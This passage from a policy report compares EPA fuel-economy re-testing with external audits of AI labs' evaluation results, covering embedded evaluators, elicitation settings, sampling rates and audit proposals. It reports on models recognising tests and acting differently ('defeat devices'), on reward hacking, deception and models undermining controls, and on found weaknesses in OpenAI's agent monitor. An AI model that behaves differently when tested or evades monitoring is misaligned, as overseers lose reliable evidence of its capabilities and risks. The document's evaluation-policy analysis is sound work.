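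Timing is another limitation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Companies use their models internally long before that, and some of the most serious risks may arise then.

METR tried to get around this with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and METR planned to repeat the exercise at intervals instead of waiting for model releases. METR could disclose only the non-public information that the companies approved.

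Outsiders have also tested safety measures. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several new weaknesses, according to METR's October 2026 summary. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March had also found several.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each let outside evaluators work on their premises. The terms differ, mainly on access.

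| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November |
| Who | Six METR employees | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | An agreed scope for each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently; OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

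Anthropic gave the METR team company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The French technology site Clubic mentioned the lack of a veto in its headline (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but they see less and have more limited rights to publish.

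OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out shared protocols for its four assessors, including a way to settle disputes and rules on conflicts of interest. The assignments are short. Apollo Research's, described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), gives six people four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or on their successors. Apollo insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

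Transluce has only six weeks, but its task comes closest to auditing a developer's tests. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without really doing the task).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the pilot fell short of the pledge.

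The formal terms don't predict how much the public gets to read. METR published three kinds of assessment of Anthropic within about ten weeks:

- For Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text.
- For a review of the August risk report's section on misaligned behaviour, Anthropic could veto publication or redact anything. It did neither, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.
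- For an assessment of research speed, on 5 November, Anthropic could redact non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

There were no redactions under the strictest terms because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. The November team saw far more confidential material, so there was more to remove. METR could at least disclose where a redaction affected its conclusions.

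METR doesn't accept payment for this work, but it accepts free access to models and computing credits to run them. It also needs the companies to keep inviting it, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them.

### No published sampling rate

No company, government body or evaluator appears to have published the share of developer-reported results that outsiders re-test. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports since March 2023. METR produced twelve of them in partnership with developers and three without the company's involvement. Those three all cover Chinese models. Two are about DeepSeek models, and one is about both DeepSeek and Qwen models.

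Fifteen reports don't yield a sampling rate, because some cover several models and the number of results companies published over the same period is unknown. The selection also isn't random. A developer usually knows in advance which model METR will evaluate, and it has to agree to the evaluation.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal body that helps choose the company's board, can request an external review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not requested one.

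### OpenAI's FrontierMath score

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. This is still one of the clearest cases of an outsider re-running a headline result, although newer models score far higher.

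OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch used 290. With samples of that size, a difference of 15 percentage points is about four standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance.

The scores likely differed for three reasons. OpenAI may have let the model use much more computing power, the two sets of problems were different, and the o3 that customers received wasn't the version OpenAI had tested in December. OpenAI's original chart also showed a lower score, close to Epoch's, for o3 with less computing power. So the 25% was probably a real result, but it came from a model and an amount of computing power that customers didn't get. Epoch's re-run left some doubt because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of its problems.

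### The survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assessed the danger from AI that automates AI research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the evidence didn't adequately support that assessment.

Sixteen people are too few for much confidence. Even a unanimous answer would be consistent with up to 17% of similar employees disagreeing (at the 95% confidence level). METR (2026) also objected to the survey's framing and cited its own research on how poorly calibrated people's answers to such questions are. It criticized the quality of the argument but offered no competing figure.

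### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

METR did have figures to support its next disagreement, which was over a claim by Anthropic. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the claim in much the same terms.

The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the figures in that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

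METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The difference between 1.97 and 2, though trivial as a measurement, matters because the threshold is 2, and a reader of the public version would have assumed that Anthropic was safely below it. The public sentence was defensible, but Anthropic left out the doubt it expressed in private.

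On the same day, METR published its own estimate. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported this as "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. The uncertainty is wide:

- The main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
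- Other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks varies gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- The team wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

Part of the disagreement may come from two meanings of "twice as fast". Anthropic's August claim compared its research with what it would have achieved without AI, while METR compared progress with an earlier period and attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI. If progress doubled and AI accounted for that share of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times the old rate, so AI made it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. On those figures, Anthropic's sentence could be literally true, but the threshold counts the whole increase as long as AI is a plausible cause.

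Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Days earlier, Anthropic had warned in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, but it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

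METR did its own reasoning for the estimate, but its data were less independent. The team worked from records and interviews and neither asked for nor got access to the unreleased models. Anthropic supplied the benchmark scores, so any error in them would also affect METR's estimate, much as a wrong road load affects EPA's laboratory re-test.

Outsiders can't check the rest of the argument because Anthropic removed so much of the evidence. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. But the public now has to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it.

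## What the fuel economy record implies for sampling AI evaluation results

Weak points of fuel economy testing besides reported road load have counterparts in AI, though some parallels are closer than others. The biggest difference is that an AI developer sometimes gains from a result that is too low.

### Test settings as the new road load

Elicitation in AI evaluations corresponds to road-load coefficients in fuel economy tests. It includes the compute limit, the number of attempts and the scaffold (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps).

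In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute measured how test results change with the number of tokens, or word fragments, that a model may read and write. They gave six leading models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, many more tokens than published tests usually allow.

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
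|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath gain comes from only 12 problems. In half of the runs, the models also learned whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it.

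Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that solves 50% of a set of dangerous tasks. It tests a model with a limit of a million tokens per task and reports a score of 42%. An outsider repeats the test with the same limit and gets 43%. With ten million tokens per task, the model would have solved 54%, enough to require the promised safeguards. Repeating more of the developer's tests with the same token limit wouldn't reveal this, just as EPA couldn't find a false road load by re-testing every car with the reported coefficients.

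The scaffold can matter as much as the token limit. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) compared how different scaffolds ranked the same models on the same tasks. Estimated agreement between the rankings ranged from 0.85 on one test to 0.15 on another, where 1 is perfect agreement, although the lowest estimate is very uncertain.

Some safety results seem less sensitive to scaffolds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a large study by Gringras in which scaffolds had only small effects on measured safety when the question format stayed the same. But *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that the effect depends on the benchmark, so an auditor can't assume that a particular safety score is robust.

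If the outsider chooses the settings, its score and the developer's can differ even though both are right, as with OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath. Running the test twice makes more sense, once with the developer's settings to check whether the developer reported its result accurately, and once with more generous settings to check whether the developer tried hard enough.

The outsider can do the first run only if they know the settings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that system cards often leave out such details. Chemical and biological tests now have a reporting standard called STREAM. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used it to compare reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

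The EU's voluntary Code of Practice comes closest to a rule on evaluation settings. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign it must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. This aim is sensible but much less precise than a coastdown standard that specifies a starting speed and a reference temperature.

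### Results borrowed from a similar model

The EU code exempts "similarly safe" models from outside evaluation, much as the general label rule let Ford put the Fusion's mpg on the C-Max. Developers may also not have to publish a summary of such a model's safety report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

An encyclopedia entry, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, explains that similarity depends partly on benchmark performance. This makes the shortcut stricter than the general label rule, which required no test of the C-Max. The shortcut can still fail if the benchmarks don't measure whatever differs between the two models, just as the label rule ignored body shape. For example, two models could score similarly on short questions even though only one can work alone for hours.

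Developers also have many more model variants than the public sees. Brundage and colleagues list internal research models, previews for business partners and versions customised for particular clients. They warn that an auditor who examines only the most visible or best-behaved system may miss a riskier one.

A full evaluation of every variant would be expensive. A developer could instead run a few of the dangerous-capability tests on each variant, then run the whole set on any variant with a score noticeably different from the original model's. An auditor could then check those few tests on a random sample of the variants.

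### The tested model and the released one

In April 2025 Meta submitted a model called "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental" to LMArena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers. The model briefly ranked second. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) reports that the Llama 4 Maverick Meta released to the public was a different model. LMArena said Meta had not interpreted its policy the way LMArena expected, and then revised the policy.

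An auditor can guard against such a switch by testing the model that customers get, as EPA does when it runs coastdown tests on production cars. This is easier for AI in some ways. EPA has to recruit car owners around Ann Arbor, while anyone can pay for access to a commercial model on the day of its release. Copies of a model are also identical, so an auditor doesn't have to allow for differences like the variation in bearing friction between cars.

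But *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) identifies two drawbacks of testing only the commercial version. Its safety filters can hide the underlying model's capabilities, and query limits may leave the evaluator with too little data. An auditor therefore needs the commercial version to check how well the safeguards work and an unfiltered version to check for a dangerous capability.

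The released system may also change after the audit. A developer can add a tool, relax a filter or send some users' questions to a different model, and any of these may affect the risk even if the audited model stays the same. An AI audit can therefore go out of date within weeks, whereas the road load of a 2014 Mini changes only with wear and new tyres. Brundage and colleagues propose a statistical "signature" of a model's behaviour, which auditors could use to confirm that the model they tested is the one in use.

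### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test, as Volkswagen's cars did. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) found that models are less likely to recognise a test when its scenario is more realistic.

Ferrara applies the legal term "defeat device" to such cases and gives it three elements: something about the input distinguishes a test from ordinary use, the system changes its behaviour in response without disclosing the change, and the change improves the test result. A model that openly refuses a dangerous request because it looks like a test doesn't qualify.

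As with Volkswagen's cars, a model that recognises the developer's test will probably recognise an outsider's exact copy too, so repeating the test has almost no power to detect different behaviour outside it. Ferrara proposes changing one suspected cue at a time and looking for a sudden change in behaviour. EPA warned in 2015, for similar reasons, that it might add unfamiliar kinds of driving to its tests.

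The legal side of the comparison is weaker. Engineers at Volkswagen wrote the cheating software, but Ferrara argues that a model can learn during training to behave differently on tests without anyone intending it. A developer might then report a misleading result in good faith. The model may also lack the kind of separate code that investigators could find in the cars. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models before release, also treats Volkswagen as a warning and argues that regulators are easier to fool when nobody fully understands how a model works.

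### When a low score is the flattering one

Carmakers gain from a high mpg figure. For an AI developer, the profitable direction depends on what the result is for.

| Result | Main use | What the developer gains from |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a maths or coding test | Attracting customers | A high score |
| How often the model deceives users | Showing that the model is safe | A low rate |
| Score on a dangerous-capability test | Deciding whether stronger safeguards are necessary | A low score |

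The last row has no equivalent in fuel economy testing, and it makes cheating harder to identify. Hyundai and Kia had to select favourable coastdown runs to overstate their cars' mileage, whereas a developer can understate a model's abilities just by using a tight token limit or an ordinary scaffold, and may do so simply to save money. McFadyen and colleagues found that tests with a fixed limit increasingly understate what newer models can do, so the error may grow even if developers don't change how they test.

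An AI evaluation score also has no true value to compare it with. A car has one road load under given conditions, which a good enough track test will find, but a model's best possible performance is unknown because a better scaffold might always raise it. On TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line, all six models were still improving when they reached the ten-million-token limit.

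The rules for settling disagreements would also have to differ. The cautious choice for mpg is the lowest figure, which a carmaker can accept instead of repeating a test, but for a dangerous capability it is the highest valid score anyone has obtained. If a developer gets 42% and an auditor gets a valid 54%, the auditor's score should therefore replace the developer's rather than be averaged with it.

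Developers have one incentive to be open about their models' abilities, which is to attract customers. A company that advertises its model's skill at finding software flaws will have trouble arguing in its risk report that the model is poor at hacking. Auditors could look for such contradictions with almost no effort.

### Six re-tests out of forty

Suppose a developer reports 40 results for a new model and 4 of them are wrong. An auditor picks 6 at random, which is EPA's usual 15%, and each re-test always exposes an error. The chance that all six come from the 36 correct results is:

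(36 × 35 × 34 × 33 × 32 × 31) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36 × 35) = 0.51

The auditor therefore has about a 49% chance of catching at least one wrong result. If each re-test has a 50% chance of exposing an error, that chance falls to 27%.

A 49% chance may be enough to discourage a developer from inflating its scores in general. It is much less useful if only one of the 40 results decides whether the model crosses a threshold, because the chance of checking that result is 6 in 40, or 15%. Finding a mistake in a routine maths score doesn't make up for missing one in the result that decides the threshold.

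This is a reason to check every result that triggers a duty and sample the rest. Suppose five of the 40 results help determine whether the developer needs stronger safeguards. The auditor re-tests all five and picks another five at random from the remaining 35. If four of those 35 are wrong, the chance of catching at least one is 48%, about the same as before. This takes ten re-tests instead of six, but it raises the chance of checking the decisive result from 15% to 100%.

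If developers chose which results belong in the first group, they could leave out an awkward one. A simple rule would be to include every test that a company's safety framework names as evidence about a threshold.

As with EPA's re-tests, the developer should have to submit all its results before the auditor chooses which ones to check. A random draw would still miss any test the developer ran but didn't report, so the auditor would also need the developer's testing logs.

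### How close is close enough?

AI evaluators have no counterpart to the 3% limit for carmakers' own repeat tests, and 3% would be far too strict for most AI tests. If a model has an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks, its scores on two runs can differ by chance by up to about 14 percentage points (at the 95% level). Keeping that difference within 3% of a 50% score, or 1.5 points, would take about 8,500 tasks. Real tests vary less, since a model solves some tasks every time and others never.

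The tolerance would have to depend on the number of tasks and on how close the score is to a threshold. If the threshold is 50%, a gap of five points matters a great deal for a model that scores 48% but not for one that scores 15%. It would be safer to treat a threshold as crossed whenever the plausible range for the score includes it, and to let the developer narrow that range with more testing.

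EPA has also had many years to learn how its laboratory's results compare with each manufacturer's on much the same driving cycles. AI evaluators rarely have that long, because models soon master a test and researchers replace it with a harder one, so the tolerance agreed for this year's hacking test may be useless for next year's.

### Proposals for repeating developers' tests

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), each requiring more access and effort than the one below. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

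| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Checks on the developer's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | The auditor runs its own tests and relies heavily on what the company says |
| AAL-2 | Several months | $1 million or more | The auditor repeats a sample of the company's internal evaluations |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Several years or continuous | Several million dollars a year | The auditor monitors the company continuously |

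They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The two highest levels aren't feasible yet.

AAL-2 is the level closest to EPA's confirmatory testing. Brundage and colleagues expect it to catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but not problems in whatever the auditor didn't sample. They don't set a sampling rate. The auditor also assumes the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. At $1 million each, yearly AAL-2 audits of ten developers would cost about $10 million, slightly less than the $11.7 million a year that EPA estimated for its own checks on all carmakers. That is a small amount for companies of this size, but it leaves out the time their staff would spend helping the auditors.

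*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes how an auditor could have the developer do most of the testing. The auditor picks the questions after the developer finishes training the model. The developer runs the model on all of them and reports the score for each, and the auditor re-runs a small random sample.

If the developer falsely raises its score on 400 questions by five percentage points, at least 20 of its marks must be wrong. An auditor who re-runs 60 questions, again 15%, has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor can re-run a smaller share of the questions when the claim is more precise, because the number the developer needs grows with the square of the precision, while the number the auditor needs grows only in proportion to it.

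The method depends on both sides marking answers the same way. Couteau and colleagues show that disagreement reduces the usable margin by twice its average size. If the auditor wants to detect a five-point error and the two markers differ by two points on average, only one point is left. Both sides would then need roughly 25 times as many questions as they would if their marks agreed. At 2.5 points of disagreement, the method stops working. It therefore suits maths problems better than judgments about whether an answer is harmful.

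The method also assumes that the developer's settings are acceptable. It could expose a false score, but not one that is too low because the model had too few tokens.

Industry has accepted part of the idea. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a group of AI developers, lists confirming a company's evaluations as one use of outside assessment, "where appropriate". Individual companies' commitments are weaker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 25% on replication by outsiders, because OpenAI promised to work with them only if it decided a model needed deeper testing.

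The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recommends a different kind of tiering, in which only some models get the more rigorous and expensive safety tests. This saves money, but it depends on the first result being right. If a developer understates a capability at that stage, nobody runs the expensive test, which is another reason to re-test the results that decide a model's tier.

### Do outsiders have the access and the skill?

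The main practical objection is that small evaluators can't do this work properly. They often see only a model's answers, know little about how the developer tested it, and get days instead of weeks for their own tests. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

One proposal gives evaluators three levels of access. At the first, they can query the model but get minimal information about it. At the second, they can see some of its inner workings. At the third, they have full access, including the ability to train it further. More access lets evaluators use better methods, but it also raises the risk that they leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards. The developer also has to assign staff to supervise them.

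Charnock and colleagues think that confidentiality agreements, restricted accounts and monitored workspaces can reduce these risks, as they do in other industries. That is plausible for most of the work, but some of the technical tools are less mature. Brundage and colleagues describe a secure system that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

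Finding skilled testers is harder than giving them access to the model. The developer knows its model best and has probably spent months learning how to get good results from it. Brundage and colleagues also warn that there are few qualified experts and that many own shares in AI companies.

An evaluator less skilled than the developer can still find some errors. If it gets a higher score on a dangerous-capability test than the developer did, and the score is valid, the developer's figure was too low. If it gets a lower score, it has learned very little, because its own methods may explain the difference. An EPA coastdown can correct a road load that is too high or too low, but a less skilled evaluator's test can only correct a capability score that is too low. Its failure to find a problem should therefore carry little weight in a decision to release a model.

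Repeating a test with the developer's own software takes less skill than designing a new one, but it misses the most problems. Smaller evaluators could reasonably check the routine results, leaving the threshold results to a few well-equipped teams with deeper access.

### Fewer models and less time to correct a mistake

EPA tests only a sample because about 600 test groups a year are too many for one laboratory. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so outsiders could examine every major release. But they can't repeat every result, given that Anthropic supplied METR with scores on 212 benchmarks for a single model. Auditors should therefore check a sample of results from each model instead of skipping some models.

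The small number of models also makes it risky to rely on catching a developer later. If a developer made the same error in the decisive result for four models in a row, and auditors checked 15% of its results each time, the chance of finding the error at least once would be 48%, and the developer might have released all four models by then.

A late correction is much less of a problem for a car than for an AI model. Hyundai and Kia paid owners for the extra fuel, and most of the harm from a wrong label is a cost that can be calculated. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't take back a model people have already downloaded or undo an attack carried out with the model's help. Auditors therefore need to finish re-testing the results used to choose safeguards before the company releases the model, or before its staff start using it if the danger comes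 from internal use. They can sample the other results afterwards.
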